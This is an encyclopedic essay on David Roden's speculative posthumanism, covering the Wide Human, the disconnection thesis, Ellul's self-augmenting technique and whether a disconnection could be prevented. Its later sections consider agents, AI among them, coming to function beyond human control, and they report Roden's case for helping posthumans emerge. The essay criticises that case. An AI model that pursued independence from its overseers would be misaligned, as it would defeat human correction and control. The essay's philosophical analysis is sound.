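# David Roden on self-augmenting technology and the limits of human control

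## Posthumans, the Wide Human and disconnection

David Roden is a British philosopher who writes about what might come after human beings. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he taught philosophy at the Open University, the British distance-learning university, from 2002 to 2022. His doctorate at Cardiff University was on deconstruction, Jacques Derrida's way of reading philosophical texts for what they rely on but try to exclude. In his main book, *Posthuman Life* (2014), Roden argues that modern technical change drives further technical change, that nobody controls it, and that it could one day produce beings who don't depend on human society. The claims about technical change matter to him largely because such beings might result from it.

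Roden calls his position speculative posthumanism. It is the claim that technical change could produce powerful agents that descend from present-day humans but are no longer human. Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, already distinguished it from transhumanism, the ethical view that people should use technology to improve capacities such as intelligence and memory. Speculative posthumanism makes no recommendation, so one can accept it and dread the prospect, or doubt that human and posthuman lives can be compared on a common scale. John Danaher, summarising the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), also distinguishes speculative posthumanism from critical posthumanism, a view common in the humanities that the unified, self-governing human subject was always a mistaken idea. Some critical posthumanists infer that a successor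 would have nothing to break away from. Roden accepts much of their picture of people as entangled with their tools but rejects this inference.

The best-known scenario for how posthumans could arise comes from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who argued in 1993 that machines able to design more intelligent machines would soon surpass humans. Roden (2012), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, starts from Vinge's scenario, but his argument assumes much less. Natural selection has produced new forms of life before, including humans, and there is no obvious reason to think that such novelty has stopped. This makes it hard to call posthumans impossible, but Roden doesn't estimate how likely they are or when they might appear.

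Roden also deliberately speaks of technical "alteration" rather than enhancement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity (health, cognition or emotion) far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology. Roden thinks this leaves out some conceivable routes to becoming posthuman. Suppose people came to share a very rich medium for thinking together that did not use language. Natural language might then fall out of use, and with it the capacity to hold beliefs that a declarative sentence can express. These people would have lost one central capacity and gained another that nobody now has a concept for. They would certainly be altered, but it is unclear whether they would be enhanced. Roden's more familiar example is the Borg of *Star Trek*, a collective with formidable powers that suppresses its individual members' capacity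 for reflection.

### The Wide Human

If posthumans descend from humans, the meaning of "human" matters. Roden distinguishes the narrow human, the biological species *Homo sapiens*, from the Wide Human, the interlocking system of people and their technologies, languages, institutions and domesticated animals. Something belongs to the Wide Human as long as it depends on that system to keep functioning and contributes, however little, to the system's operation. People are human in both senses, while toothbrushes, mobile phones and pet pigs belong only to the Wide Human.

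People and the wider system depend on each other. Cities, financial markets and air-carrier groups need people to operate and maintain them, much as an animal needs its vital organs. People also need the system. An inborn sense of number is not enough for long division, so people learn a routine that uses numerals earlier generations devised. Keeping records of a complicated economy or coordinating a state likewise takes public language and institutions. Roden adds a stronger claim from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that even having a belief requires language, because a believer must grasp that beliefs can be mistaken and must therefore be able to assess other people's. This claim is contentious, but the idea of the Wide Human does not depend on it, because the arithmetic example is enough to show that people need the system.

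Human biology and technology have long been entangled. Early dairy farmers created an environment that favoured genes for digesting milk in adulthood, and so changed their descendants' bodies without meaning to. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has proposed a similar process for language, in which early symbol use created a social world that favoured skill with symbols, and brains adapted to it. If that is right, biological humans are partly a product of earlier human technique, so it would be odd to look for the origin of posthumans in biology alone.

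The parts of the Wide Human are like organs only up to a point, and Roden's argument depends on the difference. He treats the Wide Human as an "assemblage", a term he takes from the philosopher Manuel DeLanda. An assemblage has powers that its parts lack, but its parts can detach and exist on their own, even those the whole cannot do without. A heart dies when it leaves the body, whereas a component of an assemblage may survive separation, as one does in a disconnection.

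### Descent and disconnection

Ordinary descent, from parent to child, is too narrow for Roden's purpose, since posthumans might be artificial intelligences, synthetic organisms or copies of human minds running on computers. He therefore defines "wide descent" recursively, with a starting clause and a clause that applies again to its own results. An entity is a wide human descendant if it comes out of a technically mediated process that has one of two causes:

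- A: a part of the Wide Human, whether biological, technological or mixed;
- B: something that is already a wide human descendant.

A program written by engineers is a wide human descendant by clause A. If it designs a second program, that one qualifies by clause B, and so does a third designed by the second, even if no human is involved after the first program is written. A child whose parents had its genome edited also qualifies. Strictly, so does a factory-made toothbrush. Wide descent includes so many things that it isn't enough to make something posthuman.

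The second definition does that work. A wide human descendant is a posthuman if and only if:

- I: technical alteration has caused it to stop belonging to the Wide Human; or
- II: it is a wide descendant of such a being.

Roden describes posthumans as technological things gone "feral", able to function and replicate outside the human network. A disconnection is the event in which some part of the Wide Human first acquires this independence.

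Both clauses are needed. A farm pig that escapes and breeds in the woods has left the Wide Human, but it survives there using abilities that pigs had before anyone farmed them, so clause I excludes it. Clause II covers later generations. A machine built by feral machines never belonged to the Wide Human, so it could not have left it and would not count as posthuman under clause I alone. As worded, though, clause II is too broad. If people captured such a machine and put it to work in a factory, it would still count as posthuman because of its ancestry. Roden (2018) avoids this in *Disconnection at the Limit* by defining a posthuman as something that originated in the Wide Human, or whose ancestors did, and that *now* acts outside it.

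The meaning of "disconnection thesis" has changed. In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, an extended abstract, Roden (2011) used the phrase for the possibility that humans might be unable to understand posthuman lives or to measure them by human values. From 2012 he used it in the sense defined above. The change is an improvement because it separates whether something has become independent of people from whether people can understand it. Discussions of the posthuman tend to conflate these questions, but a disconnected being might be quite easy to talk to.

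By this test there have been no posthumans. The Wide Human has gone through upheavals, such as the change from foraging to settled life, but Roden holds that technical change has never equipped any part of it to function outside it. In his view, the artificial intelligence of 2012 failed the test because people had to build and maintain it and other human artefacts had to power it. He thinks a disconnection could take many lifetimes, as the splitting of a species does, and could be incomplete, with some of the beings involved still belonging partly to the Wide Human.

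### Doing without a human essence

A natural objection is that nothing can cease to be human unless something makes it human in the first place. Essentialism holds that there are properties no human can lack (traditionally, rationality), and that a posthuman is whatever has lost one of them. Roden grants that this view is simple and would help with ethics, because we could list the essential properties and ask how bad it would be to lose each one. For example, if humans are essentially moral persons, then any route to posthumanity that destroys moral personhood is plainly a loss.

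Roden instead defines posthumans by their disconnection from the Wide Human. Belonging to the Wide Human is a relation between a part and a whole, like belonging to an orchestra, and a violinist can leave an orchestra without losing any trait that makes someone a musician. Disconnection likewise describes how something relates to the human system and implies nothing about its internal nature, so the definition works whether or not humans have an essence. In 2018 Roden also argued on practical grounds that if humans have an essential nature, nobody knows what it is, so it is best to manage without one.

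Roden also argues directly against essences. He says the best scientific explanations of how living things and societies came to be as they are appeal to interactions among particular things, not to essences. Many philosophers of biology treat a species as one large, scattered individual, a population held together by interbreeding, rather than as a type that its members exemplify. The bioethicist Nicholas Agar has used this idea to define posthumans as a population that no longer interbreeds with ordinary humans. Roden likes the approach but finds the criterion too biological, because laboratories can move genes between species and an artificial intelligence does not breed at all. He means the Wide Human to be an individual of the same general sort as a species, with technologies and institutions among its parts.

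The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found this reply to the essentialist convincing, and it does seem to answer the charge that posthumans presuppose a human essence. But it replaces the hard question "what is a human?" with the question of where the Wide Human stops, which is also hard because almost everything on Earth now depends on human activity to some degree or contributes to it. Roden came to see the difficulty himself. In the 2018 paper, he concedes that the Wide Human may be one more way of treating "us" as a fixed and privileged thing, and that the thesis supplies no criteria for telling when a disconnection has taken place.

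### Functional autonomy

A more immediate problem is that the definition as it stands would count some discarded objects as posthumans. A phone in a landfill once belonged to the Wide Human but no longer does anything for anyone. If leaving the system were enough, the phone would be a posthuman, and so would a ship's hulk or a ruined abbey. The requirement of technical alteration does not reliably exclude such cases, since a botched software update can turn a working phone into scrap. The 2012 chapter dealt with them only implicitly, through its discussion of independent functioning and replication. Roden makes the remedy explicit in 2018 by stating that only agents can disconnect.

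The account then depends on what counts as an agent. In *Posthuman Personhood*, Daryl Wennemann follows Kant in holding that a true agent is a person, someone who can reflect, answer to reasons and belong to a moral community. By that standard every posthuman would be a social being rather like us, however strange its body. Roden thinks this settles by definition a question that should stay open. He requires only some degree of what he calls functional autonomy. A minimal agent is a system that maintains itself, and its functional autonomy is its capacity to exploit its surroundings to survive while becoming useful, in turn, to other things.

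Arthritis in the back or limbs lowers a person's functional autonomy by restricting movement, and the person feels the loss of power as harm. Getting fitter or learning a skill raises it. Roden describes what changes in these cases as a capacity to affect and be affected, citing DeLanda's *A New Philosophy of Society* (2006). His account of the Wide Human also draws on DeLanda. Learning a skill shows both parts of this capacity more clearly than the other examples. Someone who learns to weld can earn a living from a shipyard, and the shipyard has a reason to keep her on.

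*Posthuman Life* builds up the notion of functional autonomy in stages, which the Japanese scholar Naomi Nemura sets out in 根村, *ポストヒューマン状況に立ち現れた＜倫理＞* (2023), an article on the ethics of disconnection. A self-maintaining system's functions are the mutually dependent processes it needs in order to exist at a given time. Whatever a function requires is a "value" for it, as water is for a root. This sense of "value" involves no feelings or opinions. A system recruits values when it carries out its functions, and it acquires further functions by doing things that are of value to other systems. Anything that does both is functionally autonomous. Requiring mutual dependence keeps the system's boundary from spreading indefinitely. A plant needs sunlight, but the nuclear reactions in the sun do not need the plant, so they are not part of its functioning.

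This account makes no mention of thoughts, wishes or a sense of self, which suits Roden because he wants to allow for agents with minds unlike ours or with nothing we would call a mind. The Notre Dame reviewer wished Roden had said more about the difference between an agent and a *moral* agent. The point is fair, since a being could have a great deal of functional autonomy and no notion of right and wrong.

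The new condition excludes the landfill phone, which does nothing to maintain itself, but it may admit too much. A bacterium maintains itself and is useful to other organisms. Suppose an engineered strain escaped from a laboratory and thrived in the soil because of the engineering. It would appear to meet every requirement, yet few people would call it the arrival of the posthuman. Roden can reply that speculative posthumanism concerns *powerful* agents, and on Nemura's reading of the book, a disconnection involves systems with a very high degree of functional autonomy. The required degree is left vague. That may be tolerable for a property that comes in degrees, but it means the definition classifies extreme cases much better than intermediate ones.

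Roden also deliberately leaves the causes open. He defines a disconnection by its result, so mind uploading, synthetic biology, artificial intelligence or something nobody has thought of could each cause one. Yet anyone who hoped to prevent or steer a disconnection would have to act on the process leading up to it. In *Letters from the Ocean Terminus*, a later piece that mixes theory with fiction, Roden calls the concept of disconnection a response to "self-augmentive disruption", which suggests that he had a particular kind of process in mind. This raises the questions of what kind of process it is and whether anyone directs it.

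## How technology augments itself, and in what sense it is autonomous

Most people would say that whether a technology is good or bad depends on what someone does with it. Philosophers call this view instrumentalism. It holds that technologies are neutral means and that only the ends they serve are open to judgement. The rival view, substantivism, treats modern technology as a force in its own right. Vaccari (2020), in *Neosubstantivism as Cosmotechnics*, identifies two theses underlying substantivism. One is that technology is autonomous, growing by its own laws, which people do not control. The other is that it carries values, so that someone who drives a car or drinks from a Styrofoam cup goes along with values they may never have chosen. Substantivists usually hold both theses, but Roden thinks technology can be out of anyone's control without imposing values of its own.

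He argues for this in a paper, *In and Out of Control*, that starts from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger and from Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French historian, sociologist and lay theologian. Heidegger rejected instrumentalism because he thought modern technology crowds out other ways of relating to Being, or roughly, other ways things can show up and make sense to people. For example, a river comes to look like a supply of hydroelectric power and little else. Ellul also rejected instrumentalism, because he thought modern technology crowds out non-technical values.

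Roden builds on Ellul, whose account he calls naturalistic. Ellul appeals to ordinary causes, whereas Heidegger makes a claim about what makes any experience of a world possible, and it is hard to say what historical evidence would count against that claim. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* lists the five causes that Ellul thought came together in the nineteenth century: a stock of scientific knowledge, a growing population, a stable and adaptable economy, a general intention to exploit technical possibilities, and a society "plastic" enough to give up its old taboos and groups. Plasticity was both a condition for technical change and an effect of it. Weaker family and village ties freed people to move to factory towns, and the spread of factories weakened those ties further.

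### Ellul on technique

Ellul uses "technique" to mean all the methods, in any activity, that people have worked out rationally and that have "absolute efficiency". *Technique and Control*, a book on Ellul's sociology, shows that he included economic planning, military logistics, advertising, teaching methods and counselling as well as machines. His main work on the subject came out in French in 1954 and in English in 1964.

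In *The Technological Society*, Ellul states two laws of self-augmentation. Within a given civilisation, technical progress is irreversible, and it tends to grow geometrically (by multiplication) rather than arithmetically (by addition). Irreversibility applies to techniques taken together, so a single technique can hit a barrier and a whole branch can even go backwards. Ellul thinks techniques as a whole stop advancing or retreat only when a society collapses. He bases this on "the whole of history", but gives little argument for such a broad claim.

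He gives further reasons why the growth should be geometric. Techniques spill over from one field into another, so a mechanical invention can change non-mechanical methods. Punched-card machines, for example, changed statistics and how some businesses were organised. Techniques also combine to form new ones, and the more techniques there are, the more ways there are to combine them. Propaganda, in Ellul's account, came out of older techniques of communication, psychology, commerce and authoritarian government.

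Ellul gives no formula for how the number of possible combinations grows, but it can be calculated. Ten techniques make 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. Twenty make 190 pairs and over a million combinations, and each further technique roughly doubles the total. Most of these combinations are worthless, so whether invention keeps pace with the number of combinations depends on how quickly people find the few that work.

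Techniques also create problems that only more technique can solve. Ellul's example is the kitchen disposal unit, which made housework easier by letting people send their rubbish down the sink. The rubbish polluted the rivers, so cities needed new ways of purifying water. Bacteria can break down the waste, but they need a great deal of oxygen, which created the further problem of how to oxygenate the rivers.

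This leads Ellul towards the claim that technology is autonomous. If each invention depends on the techniques already available, then the present state of technique determines what comes next. Ellul grants that human beings are "always necessary", but the individual inventor hardly matters, because anyone with sufficiently up-to-date training could have made the same discovery. Nobody understands the whole, so nobody coordinates it, and the separate contributions hold together only because techniques fit one another. Technical change is therefore purely causal. It has no goal, and nobody can predict where the next invention will appear, even a short time ahead.

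So far Ellul has described a process with no one in charge, but he goes much further. He says that a technique has only one properly technical use, "the one best way of doing something", and that anyone who applies moral criteria to it is asking for something other than technique. In his view, technicians who underwent a moral conversion would only become worse technicians. He believed that industry and the armed forces adopted automation because it had become possible, and that economic, political and moral considerations came afterwards. On this view, people have lost control of technique and have also begun to judge everything by its standard, efficiency.

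Technology's ability to augment itself and escape human control does not imply that it has a system of values. Rumours also multiply, combine and escape everyone's control, and nobody thinks they have values. In his later book *The Technological System*, Ellul does at least separate the two ideas, listing autonomy among the characteristics of the technological phenomenon and self-augmentation among those of its progress. But he did not become more cautious. *Technique and Control* quotes him in that book as saying that technology "ultimately depends only on itself" and is "an end in itself", and observes that he tends to play down what governments and businesses do to stimulate innovation.

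### Taking efficiency out of the theory

Roden divides Ellul's theory into a claim that the essence of technique is efficiency and an account of the conditions under which technique becomes autonomous. He rejects the claim about essence but keeps much of the account of autonomy.

Roden criticises Ellul's essence of technique by analysing the concept of efficiency, which certainly gives Ellul trouble. Efficiency compares what a method yields with what it uses up, so nobody can measure it without first deciding what to count on each side. The disposal unit is efficient if one counts minutes of housework and wasteful if one counts oxygen in the river. Ellul needs efficiency to be a standard that comes with technique itself, but someone always has to decide what a technique should be efficient at, and the concept of efficiency doesn't settle that.

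Roden also argues that the two parts of the theory are incompatible, because Ellul's account of autonomy requires techniques that people can replicate across different contexts. Techniques can spill over and combine only if they work somewhere other than where they began. If a technique had a single correct use, as Ellul claims, then moving it to a setting where it does something else would be either a misuse or the invention of an unrelated technique. The old technique would have contributed nothing as a technique in either case, so there would be no self-augmentation to explain. The process Ellul describes needs techniques that stay recognisable while their uses change.

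Ellul could weaken his claim slightly by dropping the idea of a single correct use and saying that people in every setting pick whatever method works best there. This position is consistent, and it may be the more sensible reading of him. But "best" would then mean whatever each setting happens to reward, and the settings may have very little in common.

Nordenhoug (2024), in *Technological Agency. Dialectical Freedom*, would object to an earlier step, the premise that Ellul was an essentialist. Nordenhoug long read Ellul as a purely descriptive theorist but came to see this as a mistake, because it pushes Ellul towards a determinism he wanted to reject. On Nordenhoug's later reading, some of Ellul's remarks about autonomy are as much ethical as sociological. That may well be right about Ellul's purposes, but Ellul also writes that the technical phenomenon is "a single essence" whose parts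 are "ontologically tied together", so the essentialism Roden criticizes is in the text.

Roden replaces the essence with Derrida's notion of iterability. A word must be repeatable to mean anything, but this also lets people repeat it in new circumstances and with new effects, including effects that earlier speakers would have called misuse. Derrida concludes that no fixed rules settle what a word means. In 2018, Roden gives the example of the legal right to privacy, where the history of the notion constrains what judges can do with it next but does not dictate it. Writing makes the point especially clear because a text still works when its author is absent. Derrida uses the term "generalised writing" to mean that all signs are like this.

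Roden extends the idea to techniques. A technique has a particular history but is not confined to its first purpose. To spread, it needs some mechanism of replication, such as an apprenticeship, a manual or a mould, and some mechanisms will carry it much further than others. Roden thinks this also helps explain the fragile cultural forms that grow up around particular mechanisms. Large orchestral works, to supply an example, depend on players having copied or printed parts.

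The printing press fits the account fairly well, since the same technique served opposing sides. *Technique and Control* draws on the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, who found that early print shops produced advertisements, official documents, propaganda for church and state, and seditious material for radicals.

Roden is left with a theory in which people copy techniques into new settings, where the techniques do new things and combine with whatever is already there, and the results can be copied in turn. He considers the theory's assumptions weak enough to be plausible. The process may be as self-augmenting and uncontrollable as Ellul said, but the theory no longer gives technique a dominant role in society, and Roden sees "no grounds" for claiming that the process prescribes a particular set of values.

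However, such weak assumptions limit what Roden can explain. Recipes and religious rituals also spread by copying and change as they go, so iterability alone can't explain why modern technology changes so much faster than cooking. Roden still needs something like Ellul's historical conditions or an account of unusually good replication mechanisms, and he seems to lean towards the mechanisms. A passage in *Letters from the Ocean Terminus* (partly fiction, so it deserves some caution) traces the effects of change to "disseminative infrastructure", the means by which things spread, rather than to exchange relations in the market.

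### An illustration: the punched card

The punched card, which is not Roden's example, shows how a technique can be repeated in new contexts. In the early 1800s Joseph-Marie Jacquard of Lyon, building on earlier French designs, made a loom mechanism controlled by a chain of punched cards. The holes in each card determined which threads the loom lifted for one pass of the shuttle, and the full chain produced the pattern. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage planned to use such cards to run a calculating engine, but he never completed the machine.

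The American engineer Herman Hollerith had more success with a machine for counting people. For the 1890 US census, clerks punched a card for each person, with positions for sex, age, birthplace and so on. Pins passed through the holes and closed electrical circuits, which advanced a set of counters. Hollerith said he got the idea from railway conductors, who punched descriptions of passengers into their tickets. Businesses then adopted his machines for accounting, and by the 1950s operators were feeding punched cards into electronic computers.

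Jacquard's loom, Hollerith's census machines and later computers all read holes in stiff cards, but the holes had different uses. A hole made the loom lift a thread. On Hollerith's cards it recorded a fact about a person, and on a computer's cards it could be part of an instruction or part of the data. As the use changed, so did the standard for judging how well the technique worked, from whether the loom reproduced the weaver's pattern faithfully to whether census officials got a finished count.

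The cards also depended on a good deal of other technique. They had to be of uniform size, and someone had to train the clerks. Ellul says that office machines in general are useless until a firm has reorganised its work to suit them. To mechanise its stock records, for instance, a firm needs a system for entering, grouping, totalling and comparing items.

A defender of Ellul can fairly reply that people adopted the cards each time because they saved labour, so the example doesn't show that efficiency was unimportant. It does count against the idea that a technique has one best use, since nobody could have predicted the cards' use in the census from the loom. It also shows that "nobody is in charge" can be a modest claim. Hollerith and the census officials knew what they wanted from the cards and got it, but nobody planned the route from silk weaving to computing.

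### Three things "autonomous" can mean

Calling technology autonomous can mean that nobody controls it, that it follows values of its own, or that it is functionally autonomous in Roden's sense, able to use its surroundings to keep itself going. Ellul's language often suggests all three at once.

Roden affirms that nobody controls technology as a whole. Ellul also accepted that people often govern particular techniques, as when they operate machines, build roads and print newspapers, a point The New Atlantis emphasises. Nobody controls the English language either, though anyone can choose their next sentence. Roden's claim is therefore weaker than it may sound, because it is compatible with a great deal of deliberate action by inventors, firms and states.

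Roden denies that technology follows its own values, so he does not call it autonomous in the literal sense, which Nordenhoug points out is "self law-giving". That literal sense makes Ellul's technique sound like a creature. Walter Ong, a Jesuit scholar who responded to an essay by Ellul at a conference in 1962, agreed with much of it but complained that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, later portrayed technology as a friendlier creature in *What Technology Wants* (2010). Vaccari objects to describing technology as a creature at all, because doing so hides the real forces behind technical change.

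In 2018 Roden wrote that planetary technology is "not even an autonomous monster ruled by impersonal principles of efficiency", and that its overgrowth is contrary to any end. People would at least know what such a monster favoured. For this remark he refers back to *Posthuman Life* (Roden 2014), which has a chapter on technology called "New Substantivism", although he rejects half of what substantivists believe. His denial is narrower than it first appears, because cars and Styrofoam cups may each favour some ways of living over others, as Vaccari's examples suggest, without all of technology favouring the same one.

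The remaining sense is functional autonomy, which Roden defines for self-maintaining agents, and it isn't obvious that technology as a whole is one. The idea has some merit. Power stations run the factories that make parts for power stations, and Ellul, in his later book, compares technology to an organism "tending toward closure and self-determination". Lovasz (2023), in *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology*, argues that technology is a self-referential system, autonomous from human beings and from the other systems that make up society.

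However, the technical system still needs people to run and repair it. Needing something does not rule out functional autonomy, but people and technology need each other, and on Nemura's account of Roden's book, mutual dependence marks what belongs to a self-maintaining system. People are therefore part of the self-maintaining system, which is the Wide Human. It may well have a high degree of functional autonomy, but it cannot be independent of human beings, who are among its parts. Ellul's point that any trained person will do does not change this, since a body constantly replaces its red blood cells but would die without them.

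Lovasz can avoid this result because the German sociologist Luhmann drew the boundaries of systems differently. For Luhmann, people are part of a social system's surroundings, however much it depends on them. This is a legitimate sense of "autonomous", but a system can be autonomous in this sense and still stop as soon as its operators leave, whereas disconnection requires the ability to continue without them.

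Self-augmentation is also poor evidence of self-maintenance, even setting aside the question of who does the maintaining. Ellul himself says that technique uses up wood, coal, petroleum and even water, and that only an ever faster supply of inventions can make up for the loss. Such a process could keep augmenting itself until it failed.

Roden has his own reason not to call the existing technical system functionally autonomous apart from people. If it could already maintain itself outside human society, a disconnection would have taken place, and he holds that none has. For one to occur, some part of the system would have to become independent in a way that the whole system is not. A process that nobody controls might produce such a part, but a lack of human control does not make a machine better able to maintain itself without people.

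## Why a disconnection would be hard to steer or prevent

Suppose some part of the technical system really could come to manage without people. Roden doubts that anyone could see this coming in time to stop it or influence how it went. He gives his reasons in several works, and together they make this argument:

1. No person or institution controls technical change as a whole.
2. Many technologies with little in common could cause a disconnection, and the only sure way to learn whether one of them is feasible is to build a working version.
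3. A disconnection would be diachronically emergent, meaning that nobody could infer it from the conditions it started from. People would have to let the process run.
4. Evidence against a particular technology would therefore arrive only when a disconnection was about to begin.
5. Precaution doesn't solve the problem. A blanket ban on technologies with uncertain effects would forbid almost every choice, including the choice to give a technology up, and a selective ban would need evidence that nobody has in time.

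In his 2012 chapter, Roden argued for the last four premises without the first, and concluded that people have an interest in helping posthumans emerge. The first premise comes from *In and Out of Control* and *Posthuman Life*.

### Late warnings

Roden starts from a dilemma he calls the posthuman impasse. People seem to have a duty to assess what their technology may lead to, since some posthuman futures could be wonderful and others could quickly kill everyone. But posthumans might be so unlike humans that people could not assess them fairly. In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, a trading system too fast for conscious beings to follow takes over the economy and pulverises inhabited planets. Stross can stipulate that this is dreadful, but people facing real posthumans would have to judge for themselves, perhaps without understanding them.

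The second premise follows partly from how Roden defines a disconnection. Any technology that could make part of the Wide Human independent is a possible cause, so studying one imagined route reveals little about the others. It is also hard to establish in advance whether a technology is feasible. Controlled nuclear fusion breaks no law of physics, but in Roden's view only a working model would prove for certain that people can achieve it. The same goes for anything that might cause a disconnection, but once somebody had a working precursor, the power to cause one would already exist.

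Roden takes the idea of diachronic emergence from the philosophers Paul Humphreys and Mark Bedau. John Conway's Game of Life is a standard example. It consists of a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and a simple rule that fixes each cell's next state from its present state and those of its eight neighbours. The rule is deterministic, but there is no general method for predicting what a starting pattern will eventually do, so one has to run the pattern to find out.

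One can at least run a copy of the Game of Life on a computer first. In his 2011 abstract, Roden considers simulating a disconnection in the same way, but replies that a simulation good enough to predict one might be powerful enough to start one. He later allowed that people who had observed one disconnection might be able to predict others of the same type, though this would not help them predict the first.

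### Precaution, and an argument for making posthumans

Every version of the precautionary principle puts a heavier burden of proof on people who favour a potentially very harmful activity than on people who oppose it. Anyone who wanted a disconnection would therefore have to show that it wouldn't go very wrong. If disconnections are diachronically emergent, nobody can show this beforehand, so the principle seems to forbid them.

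Roden replies that this depends on how strict the principle is. A version that rules out every option with uncertain long-range effects rules out nearly all decisions about technology. It even rules out relinquishment, because people depend so heavily on technical systems that abandoning one could be as disastrous as keeping it. A world that gave up synthetic fertiliser, for instance, would soon be short of food. Because this version forbids both using a technology and giving it up, it can't help people choose between them.

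A more sensible version requires reasonable evidence of possible harm. Regulators would "flag" suspect activities, even if the evidence was far from conclusive. Roden objects that they would lack even this evidence until a disconnection was close. He draws an analogy with nineteenth-century logic. George Boole turned logical reasoning into a kind of algebra and Gottlob Frege devised a formal notation for proofs, and the syntax of modern programming languages builds on such work. No forecaster at the time could have predicted its effect on the world, because there was no computer industry to suggest how it might be used. Roden sees no reason to think that people are better at forecasting now.

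Roden concludes that people will be better placed to assess posthumans once some exist. Since people have an interest in making that assessment, they have an interest in helping to bring posthumans about, or in becoming posthuman themselves where this would make posthumans easier to understand. He considers this compatible with moderate precaution.

The 2011 abstract went further and called for "an affirmative ethic of radical self-alteration", arguing that precaution makes sense only when people know the worst case, which they cannot know here. The later chapter is better on this point because it accepts that a posthuman future might involve the rapid extinction of all humans. That outcome is bad enough to plan against, whatever else people don't know about posthumans.

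Even the milder conclusion doesn't follow. People wanted to assess posthumans in order to decide whether to make them, and making them to find out gives up that decision. Someone can have a strong interest in knowing whether a mushroom is poisonous and still be wise not to eat it. Roden's best reply is that the decision may not be ours. If posthumans are coming regardless, it may be better to take part than to watch, and in 2011 he suggested that people who became posthuman might be able to shape posthuman life. But this reply works only if nobody can prevent a disconnection, and he needs the premise about control to show that.

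### Whether anyone is steering

Ignorance and lack of control are separate obstacles. If one laboratory did all the world's research, it could stop at the first bad sign, even if it had foreseen little. People might also foresee a danger clearly but be unable to make everyone stop. The first premise adds this lack of control to the problem of ignorance. The Notre Dame reviewer of *Posthuman Life* notes that precaution requires some control over the process that creates posthumans.

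The premise that nobody controls technology as a whole is too weak on its own to show that prevention would fail, because prevention requires control only over the dangerous part. The premise matters because a disconnection has many possible causes. If one could come from almost any branch of technology, preventing it might require control of nearly all of them.

Environmental regulation is the obvious evidence that people can steer technology. Hanks and Hanks (2015), in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, ask how Ellul's claim that technology is out of control fits with the successes of the American environmental movement. These included Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), the creation of the Environmental Protection Agency, and federal laws on clean air and water. The philosopher Feenberg, in *Critical Constructivism*, adds that many of the changes the movement won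 are now standard technical procedure, so people forget that the changes began as protest.

Hanks and Hanks answer on Ellul's behalf that such successes take place within a larger tendency that no group controls. For example, power stations dealt with acid rain by fitting scrubbers to their chimneys, remedying one technique with another. This reply has some merit, but it risks making the claim impossible to refute, because any successful regulation could count as more technique. Some successes have also been global. Chemists warned in 1974 that the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans could damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them, every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty, and production almost ceased.

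Japan's history with firearms is better evidence for Roden. By Hanks and Hanks' account, the country's rulers suppressed guns because guns undermined the samurai order, and they succeeded for as long as Japan was isolated. When foreign powers began to seem threatening in the nineteenth century, Japan went back to making guns. Rivals make it hard for a country to keep doing without a technology it has given up. This is a serious problem for preventing a disconnection, which would need to happen in only one place. However, rivalry between states is a political condition that treaties sometimes change.

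Feenberg's more basic objection is that a technology usually has several workable designs, and whoever holds power chooses among them. He attributes the surveillance and targeted advertising of today's internet to corporate control, and notes that privacy advocates want to return to its earlier, decentralised structure. Vaccari thinks that talk of spontaneous acceleration conceals such choices. He writes that believers in the Singularity present innovation as free of vested interests, when a few powerful people manage it. For example, describing nuclear power as simply growing out of earlier techniques would omit the US Congress's decision in 1957 to cap the industry's liability for major accidents, because full insurance would have been prohibitively expensive.

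Vaccari's charge fits Kevin Kelly better than Roden, who denies that technology has aims. A good reply to Feenberg is that having power over technology is different from controlling where it goes. Feenberg follows Marx in treating capitalists as agents of anonymous structures. Competition forces them to act in certain ways or go out of business, whatever they want. The political theorist Langdon Winner describes the result as technological drift, in which innovations interact in ways nobody anticipated and nobody directs where society goes. One of his examples is the Skolt people of northern Finland, who took up snowmobiles in the 1960s to round up reindeer. They adopted the machines for good reasons, but with results they hadn't chosen. The herds shrank, many families could no longer afford to keep animals, and a fairly equal society became unequal.

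The premise holds in a modest form. People steer particular technologies, occasionally worldwide, but mostly late. Feenberg says public demands almost always come after a technology's release. Late correction works tolerably well for a polluted river, which people can clean up, but it would work badly for a disconnection, because whatever had disconnected would no longer depend on the people trying to correct it.

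### Blocking what nobody can predict

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that precaution will fail because the outcome is unpredictable. People may be able to block the activities that could lead to an outcome even if they can't predict it. Nobody has a general method for predicting patterns in the Game of Life, but a pattern on a ten-by-ten board can never have more than a hundred living cells.

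Biologists have set limits of this kind. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed on guidelines for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, although they did not know which experiments, if any, would prove harmful. For some of the riskier work, they recommended using bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. That precaution comes close to preventing a disconnection directly. Roden stresses that the possible causes of a disconnection have little in common, but they would all produce something that can maintain itself without people. Regulators could restrict work towards that result, whichever technology it involved.

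Roden's own qualifications leave room for human intervention. He says that a working precursor could put people at the start of a disconnection, but adds in a footnote "absent defeaters" and refers to the philosopher David Chalmers, whose list of defeaters includes active prevention. Roden also thinks a disconnection could take many lifetimes, so people at the start of one might have plenty of time to act.

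He probably exaggerates how late the evidence would come, too. People often have good grounds for thinking a technology is feasible before anyone builds a prototype, even if only a prototype would prove it for sure. The physicists who designed the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima were confident enough not to test a complete one first. Nobody in Boole's day could have flagged his work as dangerous, but nobody needed to, because Alan Turing was suggesting by 1951 that machines might eventually take control, when no computer could come close to maintaining itself. Turing was speculating, but Roden's flags don't require conclusive evidence.

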